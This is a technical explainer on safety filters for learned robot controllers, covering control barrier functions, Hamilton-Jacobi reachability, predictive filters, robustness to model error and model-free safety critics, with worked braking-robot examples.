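# Model-free safety filters for learned robot controllers, their guarantees and their effect on task success

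## What a safety filter does, and what it means to build one without a dynamics model

A safety filter is software that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets safe actions through unchanged, and replaces any that would lead to a failure such as a collision, a fall or a dropped object. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance, and they used it before neural networks controlled aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the controller was a student pilot. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. When a crash was imminent, an automatic system that had until then left the controls alone rolled the wings level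 and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Robot controllers are now often neural networks, which engineers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by a numerical reward) or by imitation of human demonstrations. It is very hard to establish by inspection that such a network will never propose a dangerous action. A filter avoids this problem because its check does not depend on how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the filter is no harder to verify when the controller is more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. The filter does need a way to predict where an action will lead. Classical filters use equations for how the robot moves, while model-free filters learn to predict this from experience.

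### The control loop and the three parts of a filter

A robot controller works in a loop, many times a second. At each step the sensors supply the state x, meaning the quantities that suffice to predict what happens next, usually the positions and velocities of the robot and of the things around it. The nominal policy, which is the learned controller that proposes actions to do the task without regard to the filter, turns the state into an action u, such as a set of motor torques. The action moves the robot to a new state and the loop starts again. A dynamics model is a rule, known or learned, that predicts this step:

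x_next = f(x, u)

Real machines depart from any such rule because of wind, worn motors and errors in the rule itself. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings many earlier methods under one scheme, therefore adds a disturbance term to f. The definitions below omit this term for simplicity.

Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into three parts. The monitor gives a score Δ(x, u) to the proposed action in the present state. The fallback policy is a controller whose only aim is to stay out of failure, for instance by braking. The intervention rule settles which action the motors receive. In the commonest form, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write out, the rule is a switch:

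executed action = u_nominal if Δ(x, u_nominal) > Δ_min, and u_fallback otherwise

Other filters look for the safe action closest to the proposed one and execute that.

The fallback policy matters even in a filter that hardly ever uses it. A sound monitor passes an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe after that action. If the fallback can keep the robot safe at the start, it still can after one step, because either the monitor passed an action that preserves this ability or the fallback itself acted. The same reasoning applies to every later step. So the filter can keep the robot safe without ever running the fallback, provided the fallback could safely take over at any step. Hsu and colleagues prove this as a general theorem and derive the guarantees of several families of filter from it.

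On a real machine, the safety argument needs more than a correct formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails.

### Which states are safe

The designer begins by specifying the failure set, which is the set of states that the robot must never enter. The safety margin g(x) assigns each state x a number that is negative exactly when x is in the failure set. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, Hobbs and colleagues use the distance between them minus 30. For a robot in front of a wall, the margin can be the distance d to the wall, where d < 0 means that the robot has driven into it.

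A positive margin describes only the present. Let the robot move towards the wall at speed v, and let a be the greatest deceleration that its brakes can produce. Under full braking it comes to rest after travelling v²/(2a). It can therefore stay safe exactly when that length fits into the distance it has left:

v² ≤ 2ad

With a = 2 m/s² and v = 1 m/s the robot needs 0.25 m. At twice the speed it needs a full metre.

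Now suppose the robot is 0.10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s. The margin is positive, but even under full braking, the robot hits the wall about 0.11 seconds later at about 0.77 m/s, and any other action gets it there sooner. The condition "not touching the wall now" therefore includes states from which no controller can prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues treat the same system with a = 1, as a car driving at a wall, and mark a region of inevitable collision between the safe states and the collisions.

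A set of states is invariant under a given controller if a robot that starts in the set never leaves it. The set is controlled-invariant if, from any state in it, some choice of actions keeps the robot inside forever. In the wall example, the set d ≥ 0 is not controlled-invariant, because the robot at 0.10 m hits the wall even under full braking. Adding the condition that v² ≤ 2ad whenever the robot is approaching the wall gives a controlled-invariant set, because full braking then keeps the robot in the set until it stops.

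Many controlled-invariant sets avoid failure, but some are useless. Hsu and colleagues give the example of all collision-free positions in which the robot is at rest. The robot can stay in that set only by never moving. A designer would like the maximal safe set, the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state (Hobbs and colleagues use the older name, viability kernel). In the wall example, it is the set just described. A least-restrictive filter intervenes only when the proposed action would leave the maximal safe set. The size of the set directly affects the task. A filter that required a metre of clearance at 1 m/s, where 0.25 m is enough, would prevent no additional collisions with the wall and would keep the robot from doing anything near a wall at that speed.

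### Nagumo's condition

Checking invariance by following every possible path for ever is hopeless. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a way round this in 1942. A continuous path cannot leave a set without crossing its boundary, so it is enough to look at the boundary and make sure that the motion there never points outwards. Describe the set by a function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, and let F(x, u) be the rate at which the state changes. The condition is then

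∇h(x) · F(x, u(x)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. Where h is zero, h must not be falling. Hobbs and colleagues state the condition in this form, as necessary and sufficient when F, h and the controller are regular enough. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives the original paper in English and shows why the regularity is needed. If the equations of motion are merely continuous, several paths may start from the same state, and Nagumo's first theorem guarantees only that one of them stays in the set for a while. A later theorem also assumes a limit on how sharply the motion can differ between neighbouring states, which ensures that every path stays in the set.

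The wall shows the condition at work. Take h = d first. Its rate of change is −v, which is negative for a robot that arrives at the wall with any speed, and since the action does not appear in the expression no amount of braking can repair it. Now take h = 2ad − v², and write u for the acceleration towards the wall, which lies between −a and a. The rate of change is

−2av − 2vu = −2v(a + u)

For a robot moving towards the wall, this is negative unless u = −a, which is full braking. So the set satisfies the condition, and the calculation also gives the least-restrictive filter, which allows any action inside the set and requires full braking on its boundary. Control barrier functions, a standard tool of classical filters, extend the condition to the interior of the set, so the robot starts to slow down earlier.

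A digital controller holds each action until the next step, so it cannot act at the exact moment the robot reaches the boundary. The monitor therefore has to check the state that the action leads to. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the robot is 0.30 m from the wall at 1 m/s, the current state is safe, with 5 cm to spare. But if the nominal policy proposes to hold the speed, the robot will be 0.20 m from the wall one step later and will need 0.25 m to stop, so the filter has to intervene now. A switching filter would brake at the full 2 m/s². A filter that looks for the nearest safe action would choose a deceleration of about 0.95 m/s², which is enough to keep the robot safe.

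### Why the model is often missing

This was easy because the dynamics model had one unknown number, the strength of the brakes. Using a neural network as the nominal policy does not change the calculation, since the filter does not depend on how the policy works. The difficulty comes from the tasks people now give these policies, which tend to involve contact with objects and control from camera images.

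*Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard equation of motion for a robot arm, which has terms for inertia, centrifugal and Coriolis forces, and gravity. Engineers can usually work out these terms for an arm moving freely through the air. When the gripper closes on an object, the equation must also include the object's mass and shape. Contact forces appear when a finger touches the object and vanish when it lets go, and they depend on friction that nobody has measured. Size can also make a system hard to model, even without contact. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) notes that full models of systems from cars to walking robots are complex and may be difficult to determine in practice.

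When a policy works from camera images, the filter may lack a state as well as a dynamics model. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps images and a verbal instruction to actions, and it need not compute the position of the cup it is reaching for, so a filter whose equations use that position must get it from another source. The filter could work from the image directly, but even the small colour images of 128 by 128 pixels in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) contain 49,152 numbers each. According to Hsu and colleagues, the classical method of computing a maximal safe set on a numerical grid becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. There may also be no formula for the safety margin, because a failure such as a spilled drink is easy to recognise but hard to define in coordinates. *How to Train Your Latent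 Control Barrier Function* (2025) therefore assumes that the designer has no hand-made state, dynamics or failure set.

### What "model-free" refers to

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) sorts learned filters into model-based and model-free ones. The distinction is not always clear, because authors apply "model-free" to different things. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use it to describe how the nominal policy learns, and their theory takes the filter as given. When the term does describe the filter, it helps to distinguish what was used in training from what the filter uses at runtime.

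| Source of knowledge in training | Dynamics model at runtime | Model-free from here on? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the real system only | None | Yes |
| Experience from a simulator | None | Yes |
| Varies | A simulator that the filter queries about each action | No |
| Varies | A simplified model of motion | No |
| A predictor learned from data | None, or the same predictor | No |

In the strictest sense, a model-free safety filter uses no model at any stage. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Learning to Safety* that safety filters typically rely on predictive models derived from physics or data, and propose determining safe inputs directly from the data instead. For many robots, this data is hard to collect, because a learner that has to experience failures to recognise them will damage the machine. Hsu and colleagues call this kind of learning impractical on robots that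 lack a good simulator.

Many developers therefore train the filter in a simulator and put only the trained network on the robot. The Princeton project *Safety with Agency* learns a safety critic, a function that predicts how safe the future will be after a given action, through black-box interaction with the system. Its developers believe their filter is the first fully model-free one based on a control barrier function. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, also learn a filter for black-box systems "without model knowledge". *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies the idea to a robot hand with sixteen action dimensions. The filter trains in the same environment as the nominal policy and takes about four hours.

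How such a filter does without f at runtime is easiest to see in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026). An ordinary barrier constraint contains the dynamics, so nobody can evaluate it without them. The replacement, in its simplest form, compares two learned numbers:

Q(x, u) ≥ β(V(x))

V scores the safety of the current state, Q scores the safety of the proposed action in that state, and β sets how much of the current safety must remain after the next step. For the robot at the wall, the filter would use the score it learned in training for continuing at 1 m/s from 0.30 m away, rather than calculate a stopping distance.

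A simulator is a dynamics model, but these filters can still be called model-free because the learning algorithm treats the simulator exactly as it would treat the robot, taking an action and recording what follows. The same algorithm could run unchanged on the physical robot, though some hardware would break. The simulator's errors do pass into the filter. If the simulated brakes manage 2 m/s² and the real ones only 1.5, the filter will let a robot moving at 1 m/s come within 0.25 m of an obstacle when it needs 0.33 m to stop. Training without equations also still requires someone to specify failure, by supplying either the safety margin or examples from which a network can learn it.

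The same substitution is impossible for a filter that queries a simulator at runtime. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) calls its method model-free because it needs no equations, only a function that returns the next state for any state and action. That function can be a detailed simulator or a neural network, but either one is a black-box dynamics model. The filter tests a candidate action by simulating one step, as the survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. A physical robot cannot replace this function because it cannot undo an action after seeing the result.

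Molnar and colleagues use "model-free" differently, to mean that the filter does not use the full equations of motion. It still uses a simplified model. The filter computes a safe velocity from the geometry of the robot and its obstacles, and an existing controller makes the robot follow that velocity. The safety proof holds only if this controller corrects its tracking errors faster than the filter allows the robot to approach the boundary. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that building or tuning the controller may require the full model.

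The term "model-free" also excludes safety filters that rely on a learned dynamics model. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a dynamics model to recorded data and then trains the filter entirely on that model's predictions. The method needs no hand-written equations, but the filter can be no better than the model's predictions of the next state. Filters that learn inside a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera image will change, are not model-free either.

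*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that learns its parameters by reinforcement learning and runs without a dynamics model, so it is model-free in the sense of the table. Its certificate, however, does require a dynamics model. Certifying the filter involves checking that the next state, Ax + Bu, stays inside the safe set for every starting state in that set. This check requires knowing the matrices A and B, which are the dynamics model for a linear system.

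## Filters that use a known dynamics model

Engineers who have a dynamics model usually build their filters with control barrier functions, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or predictive control. All three keep the robot inside a controlled-invariant set. They differ in how they find that set and in whether the heavy computation happens before or while the robot moves.

### Control barrier functions

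A filter that enforces only Nagumo's condition brakes late and hard. Some older barrier methods required that h never fall anywhere in the set. For the robot at the wall, that would mean full braking whenever it moved forward, even from across the room. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between the two:

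ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes when the robot takes action u in state x, and α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a positive constant times h, and from here on α stands for that constant. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary. On the boundary h may not decrease at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. Since h can shrink no faster than exponentially, it never reaches zero if it starts above zero. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state of the set, at least one available action satisfies the condition.

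The dynamics model comes in when the filter computes ḣ. In many robots the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor torques do, so the rate of change of the state has the form F₀(x) + G(x)u. Then ḣ is linear in u as well, and the filter can find the nearest permitted action by solving

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² over the available actions u

subject to ∇h(x) · (F₀(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

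This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers for a human-sized walking robot and for scale cars that solve quadratic programs 200 to 1,000 times a second. Their own program also includes the task as a soft constraint, which the program relaxes when the task conflicts with safety. The version above, which leaves the task to the nominal policy, appears in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial review by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues that covers model-based filters and their extensions to learned models.

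For the braking robot, a convenient choice is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With u as the acceleration towards the wall, ḣ = −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives, for a robot moving towards the wall,

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The solution to the quadratic program is then simply the nominal acceleration or this cap, whichever is lower. For example, if a = 2 m/s², v = 1 m/s and d = 0.5 m, then h = 0.25 m. With α = 2 the cap is −1 m/s², so the robot must already brake at half strength, while with α = 4 the cap is 0 and the robot may hold its speed. If the nominal controller keeps the speed at 1 m/s, the filter first intervenes 0.75 m from the wall with α = 2 and 0.50 m from it with α = 4, though the robot could still stop in time by braking fully from 0.25 m. As α grows, the filter approaches the least-restrictive one.

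Hsu and colleagues show that if a digital controller acts every Δt seconds, α must stay below 1/Δt, which is 10 when Δt is 0.1 seconds. With α = 20, the cap for a robot 0.30 m from the wall at 1 m/s is zero, so the robot holds its speed, and one step later it is too close to stop. The proof ignores changes in ḣ within a step, so practical implementations usually add a small buffer.

The filter guarantees that a robot that starts in the set stays in it, whatever the nominal policy proposes. This guarantee requires an exact model, exact knowledge of the state, and a controller whose output is Lipschitz continuous, so that small changes in the state cannot produce arbitrarily abrupt changes in the action. Ames and colleagues prove that the output of their quadratic program is Lipschitz continuous when the program has no limits on the action, but say that this continuity is not assured when it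 includes such limits.

Whether h is a CBF also depends on those limits. Ames and colleagues simulate adaptive cruise control, in which a car should drive at 22 m/s but stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. Their first barrier function is the gap minus 1.8 times the car's speed. The car keeps its distance, but the program outputs accelerations outside the usual comfort limits because the function doesn't account for how hard the car may brake. They therefore build a second function from the distance the car needs to slow down within its limits. For lane keeping, they derive the same formula as for the braking robot, with the distance to the lane's edge in place of d and the sideways speed in place of v.

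In these examples the motion is simple enough to solve by hand. For a walking robot or an arm among obstacles, the designer has to find an h for which a permitted action exists everywhere in the set. Wabersich and colleagues still describe how to do this in a principled way, especially with limited actions, as an open research question. Designers often settle for a set that is smaller than necessary. The filter can also reduce task success, because the nearest permitted action can bring a robot to rest short of its goal, a problem described in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020).

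### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes the guesswork by computing the maximal safe set directly. It uses the safety margin g, which is negative exactly in the failure states, and defines a value function:

V(x) = the largest, over all ways of acting from x, of the smallest margin g that the robot will ever have

If V(x) is negative, the robot will fail at some point whatever it does. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 are therefore the maximal safe set. The name comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time. In discrete time the computation starts with V = g and repeats one update for every state:

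V_new(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V_old(f(x, u)) }

Each round of the computation extends the prediction by one time step. For the robot 0.10 m from the wall at 1 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the value starts at 0.10, the present distance. Full braking is the best action and leaves the robot 0.01 m from the wall after one step, so the first round lowers the value to 0.01. The second round lowers it to −0.06, which shows that the crash is inevitable. The value reaches −0.15 in the fifth round and stays there, because by then the braking robot would have come to rest 0.15 m inside the wall if the wall hadn't stopped it.

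The filter passes the nominal action if V(f(x, u_nominal)) ≥ 0 and otherwise executes the action that maximizes the next V. With an exact V, this is the least-restrictive filter. The theorem behind it, as Wabersich and colleagues state it, is that the set where V(x) ≥ ε is controlled-invariant for any ε ≥ 0. A designer who has only an approximate V can therefore make the filter intervene slightly early, using ε as a buffer against numerical error.

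For a robot moving towards the wall, V equals d − v²/(2a), which is the h of the CBF filter. Hsu and colleagues note that, more generally, V is a valid CBF for the maximal safe set wherever it is continuously differentiable. A switching filter can chatter, alternating rapidly between the nominal policy and the fallback, when the policy keeps driving the robot towards the boundary of the safe set. Using V in the quadratic program instead keeps the maximal safe set and brakes the robot gradually.

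V is hard to compute for systems with many variables. The standard algorithms store V on a grid that covers the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points. Six need 10¹², which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, so the practical limit is about six variables. An arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points. Yin and colleagues note that the exponential growth persists on graphics processors. Engineers can sometimes split a system into smaller parts or start from a good initial guess. They can also replace the grid with a neural network trained to approximate V, sometimes from experience alone.

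### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter never computes the safe set in advance. At every step it looks for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the search as an optimisation over N future actions:

minimise ‖u_nominal − u₀‖ over u₀, …, u_{N−1}

subject to

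- x₀ = the present state, and x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- no x_i in the failure set, and every u_i within the robot's limits
- x_N in the terminal safe set

The terminal safe set is a set of states in which the designer already has a controller that keeps the robot safe indefinitely. The filter executes only the first action of its plan, u₀, and plans again at the next step. If some safe plan starts with the nominal action, the filter passes that action unchanged.

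If the filter finds a plan at one step but not at the next, it solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter. This shorter problem must have a solution because, with an exact model, the robot is where the old plan predicted, and the rest of that plan still leads safely to the terminal set in N − 1 steps. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the horizon reaches zero, the robot is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over. One successful plan at the start therefore guarantees safety for all time, given an exact model and a valid terminal set.

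For the robot at the wall, the terminal set can be all collision-free positions at rest. This set was useless as a safe set by itself, but it works well here because the robot only has to remain able to reach it. The robot's freedom depends on the horizon. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a = 2 m/s², the robot can slow down by at most 0.6 m/s in three steps, so a filter with N = 3 would find no plan for a robot moving at 1 m/s, even ten metres from the wall. The horizon has to be at least six steps for the robot to hold 1 m/s for one step and then stop.

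A longer horizon makes the optimisation problem larger, and the filter has to solve it in every control cycle. With linear dynamics and linear constraints, the problem is again a quadratic program. With nonlinear dynamics it is harder, and Yin and colleagues describe the computing time of such filters as substantial and unpredictable, which is a problem because the filter must finish before the next motor command.

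Model predictive shielding, which Hsu and colleagues also review, simulates the nominal action for one step and a fixed fallback policy after that, and passes the action if the simulated robot reaches the terminal set safely. It takes less computation and does not optimise. Hsu and colleagues use it to prove safety for a robot in an unmapped but static building. The filter rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a stop inside the space it has already seen to be free. The proof assumes a correct model of the robot's motion and a sensor system that never marks occupied space as free.

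### The methods compared on one pendulum

Wabersich and colleagues apply all the methods to a simulated inverted pendulum driven by a motor. The pendulum must stay within 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) of vertical and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians from vertical, so in much of the permitted region it is too weak to stop the pendulum from eventually breaking a limit. The nominal controller applies full torque for six seconds, reversing direction every two seconds, and then switches to balancing the pendulum.

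| Filter | Safe set | Motor command | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simple linear controller | Small | Strong chatter | Very little |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | Near the maximum | Some chatter | About a minute in advance, on a grid of 101 by 201 points |
| CBF | Smaller than Hamilton-Jacobi | Smooth | One small quadratic program per step |
| Predictive, 20 steps | Near the maximum | Smooth | Several orders of magnitude more at runtime |

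All of the filters kept the pendulum safe. Those with the largest safe sets changed the nominal commands least, and the two-step predictive filter changed them most. The 20-step predictive filter had a slightly larger safe set than the Hamilton-Jacobi filter, because the Hamilton-Jacobi filter used a buffer of ε = 0.02.

Wabersich and colleagues also computed an ideal filter that had access to all the nominal commands in advance. It overrode the controller only for about the first two seconds, and it beat every real filter by much more than the real filters differed from one another. A least-restrictive filter intervenes only as much as safety requires at each moment, which may not minimize the total intervention over a whole task. The comparison covers a single system with two state variables and a perfect model, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a real arm.

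### When the model is wrong

All the guarantees so far assume that the robot moves exactly as f predicts. Suppose again that the real brakes are weaker than the model's, this time 1.6 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². Under a least-restrictive filter, a robot moving at 1 m/s starts braking 0.25 m from the wall and hits it at √(1 − 2 × 1.6 × 0.25) ≈ 0.45 m/s. The filter's calculation would give no warning beforehand, because h is never negative before braking begins.

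A CBF filter with a low α may still prevent a collision under the same error because it starts braking earlier. If the brakes deliver 80 percent of every commanded deceleration and the nominal policy keeps trying to hold 1 m/s, the filter with α = 2 still keeps the robot off the wall. With α = 4 it brakes later, and the robot hits the wall at about 0.17 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies this kind of tolerance to errors in the dynamics. Part of the tolerance comes from the condition outside the safe set, where h is negative. There the filter must make h rise, so a robot pushed slightly out of the set returns to it. This requires the actuators to have spare strength. In the wall example they have none, because at the boundary of the safe set the robot is already braking as hard as the model allows.

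Robust filters include the error in the design. The designer adds a disturbance w to the model, x_next = f(x, u, w), states a bound on w, and requires safety for every disturbance within the bound. For the braking robot, let the real acceleration differ from the commanded one by up to 0.4 m/s². It may seem enough to keep h and tighten the condition on ḣ to cover the worst case, which gives the cap a(αh/v − 1.2). On the boundary, where h = 0, that cap is −2.4 m/s², and the robot cannot command more than 2. So the old set is no longer controlled-invariant, and the designer needs a smaller one, built on the 1.6 m/s² that the robot can count on:

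h = d − v²/(2 × 1.6)

At 1 m/s, the robot must now stay 0.31 m from the wall instead of 0.25 m. With α = 2 and the wall 0.5 m away, the cap on acceleration drops from −1 to −1.4 m/s². If the brakes were perfect, the extra distance and harder braking would be unnecessary.

The reachability version puts the worst disturbance into the update:

V_new(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_old(f(x, u, w)) }

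The Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit and evasion games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, assumes that the disturbance is always the most harmful one permitted. Solving it gives the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe against every permitted disturbance. On a grid, the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

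In a predictive filter, the designer tightens the constraints along the plan. Errors accumulate, so the later a state comes in the plan, the further it must stay from the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger shrink the limits at step i by the fraction

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the size of the first reduction and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how fast feedback can pull the robot back to its planned path (smaller is faster). They prove that for every ε there is some model error small enough for the filter to tolerate. If the error stays below that level with a given probability, and the filter finds a plan at the start, the robot stays safe for all time with at least that probability. The proof needs a valid terminal set and a system that feedback can hold near its planned path.

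The test was a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up without passing the vertical by more than 5 degrees. The filter's model came from data and improved after each attempt. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking the limits, while the same learner without the filter broke them. The settings were ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 with a 20-step plan. By the formula, these settings shrink the terminal set's limits by about 38 percent, which is a large loss for a 2 percent reduction per step.

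The designer must judge how large the real disturbance can be and set the bound accordingly. If the bound is too wide, the safe set may become too small for the task. Hsu and colleagues describe robots that freeze in crowds because their filters allow for the worst possible behaviour from every pedestrian, and prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a provably safe gap in moderately busy traffic. If the bound is too narrow, the real disturbance will sometimes exceed it and the guarantee no longer applies. A predictive filter may then find no plan, even with a shortened horizon. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second planning problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Its solutions steer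 the system back towards states from which the original filter works, but the robot may violate its constraints on the way.

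## Learning from experience which actions are safe

A reachability filter uses the dynamics model to compute V and to predict where a proposed action leads. Without a model, a learning algorithm has only recorded transitions, each consisting of the robot's state x, the safety margin g(x), the action u it took and the next state x′. With enough transitions, the algorithm can train a safety critic Q(x, u) that scores each proposed action, and the filter compares that score with a threshold.

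### Why a sum of rewards suits safety badly

Reinforcement learning normally trains a policy to maximize the sum of rewards, but safety depends on the worst moment. Suppose one robot passes through five states with margins of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, while another spends five steps at a margin of 0.2. The first robot fails in the last state, where its margin is negative, and the second never fails. If the margin is used as the reward, the first robot still scores higher, with a total of 1.9 against 1.0. Scoring each robot by its smallest margin gives −0.2 and 0.2, which correctly ranks the second robot higher.

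Developers who add a penalty for failure have to find the right size for it. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a point that moves steadily upwards, steers only sideways, and must reach a target box without touching any obstacle. A learner that minimised a sum of costs did well only with a suitable collision penalty, and even then it often passed close to the obstacles. When it started below two thin obstacles that blocked the way, it ran into them. A learner that used the worst margin along the path succeeded from nearly every position where success was possible. Part of the gap may arise because the sum-based learner discounted the future much more heavily (0.95 per step against 0.9999).

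Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of rewards while limiting the expected total of violations. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) object that any limit above zero permits some violations, and that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior knowledge of the environment.

### The safety Bellman equation

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one. For safety, it is

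Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

The worst margin from now on is the lower of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state onward. This is the reachability update of the previous section, with a recorded next state x′ in place of f(x, u). By repeating the update over many transitions, the algorithm passes the negative margin of a failure back, one step at a time, to the actions that made the failure unavoidable.

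The equation can have many solutions, which is a problem for learning. For a parked robot with a margin of 0.5 whose only action is to stay where it is, the equation is Q = min{0.5, Q}, and every number up to 0.5 satisfies it. If the critic starts with a guess of −1, the update never changes it. The grid method avoids this problem by starting from V = g and computing every state exactly. A neural network starts from arbitrary values and makes errors during training, and the update may never correct them.

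Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

For the parked robot, the only solution is now 0.5. At γ = 0.9, a first guess of −1 becomes −0.85, then −0.715, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. In general, if two candidate critics differ by at most D anywhere, they differ by at most γD after one update, because taking the minimum and the maximum cannot widen the difference and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Such an update is a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting point. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) states the theorem for a discounted critic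 of this kind.

Fisac and colleagues checked safe sets from Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times as many as grid-based methods can handle. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges for a closely related equation when it stores a separate value for every combination of state and action and keeps trying all of them. They note that deep networks, such as those used for the larger systems, lack this guarantee. In their simulated lunar lander, the network had a false-success rate of 20 percent, where a false success is a state from which the network predicts a safe arrival but its own policy fails.

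### What the discount does to the values

Discounting makes the earlier states in the chain of five margins appear safer than they are. If the robot stays in the last state once it has failed, the value there is −0.2. At γ = 0.9, the state before it has a value of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.15, and the same calculation gives the values of the earlier states.

| Margin | True worst margin to come | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
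|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.055 | −0.171 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.017 | −0.180 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.085 | −0.188 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.150 | −0.195 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

At γ = 0.9 the first state has a positive value, although nothing can prevent the failure. A filter with a threshold of zero would therefore let the robot enter that state. More training would not change this, because the values are exact solutions of the discounted equation.

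One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at each step. At γ = 0.9, the episode has only a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of lasting until the robot in the first state fails; otherwise it ends while the margin is still positive. The discounted value is never below the true one, so a zero threshold can classify unsafe states as safe. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues found that the error changes direction when the robot must also reach a target. Ending an episode early then counts as a failure because the robot has not arrived yet, so their discounted values are never too optimistic.

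Raising the threshold above zero does not solve this problem at γ = 0.9. In the chain, a threshold above 0.055 would stop the robot in the doomed first state, but it would also stop a robot parked safely at a margin of 0.05, which has a value of exactly 0.05. No threshold classifies both states correctly. A threshold can shift the boundary of the safe set but cannot correct the order of the values, so γ has to be close enough to 1 for the time scale of the task. If the margin had stayed at 0.7 until the last step, a state 26 steps before the failure would get a positive value even at γ = 0.99. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, that is a warning time of about 1.3 seconds.

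A γ close to 1 slows learning. Halving an error takes 7 updates at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99, so developers often start with a low γ and raise it during training.

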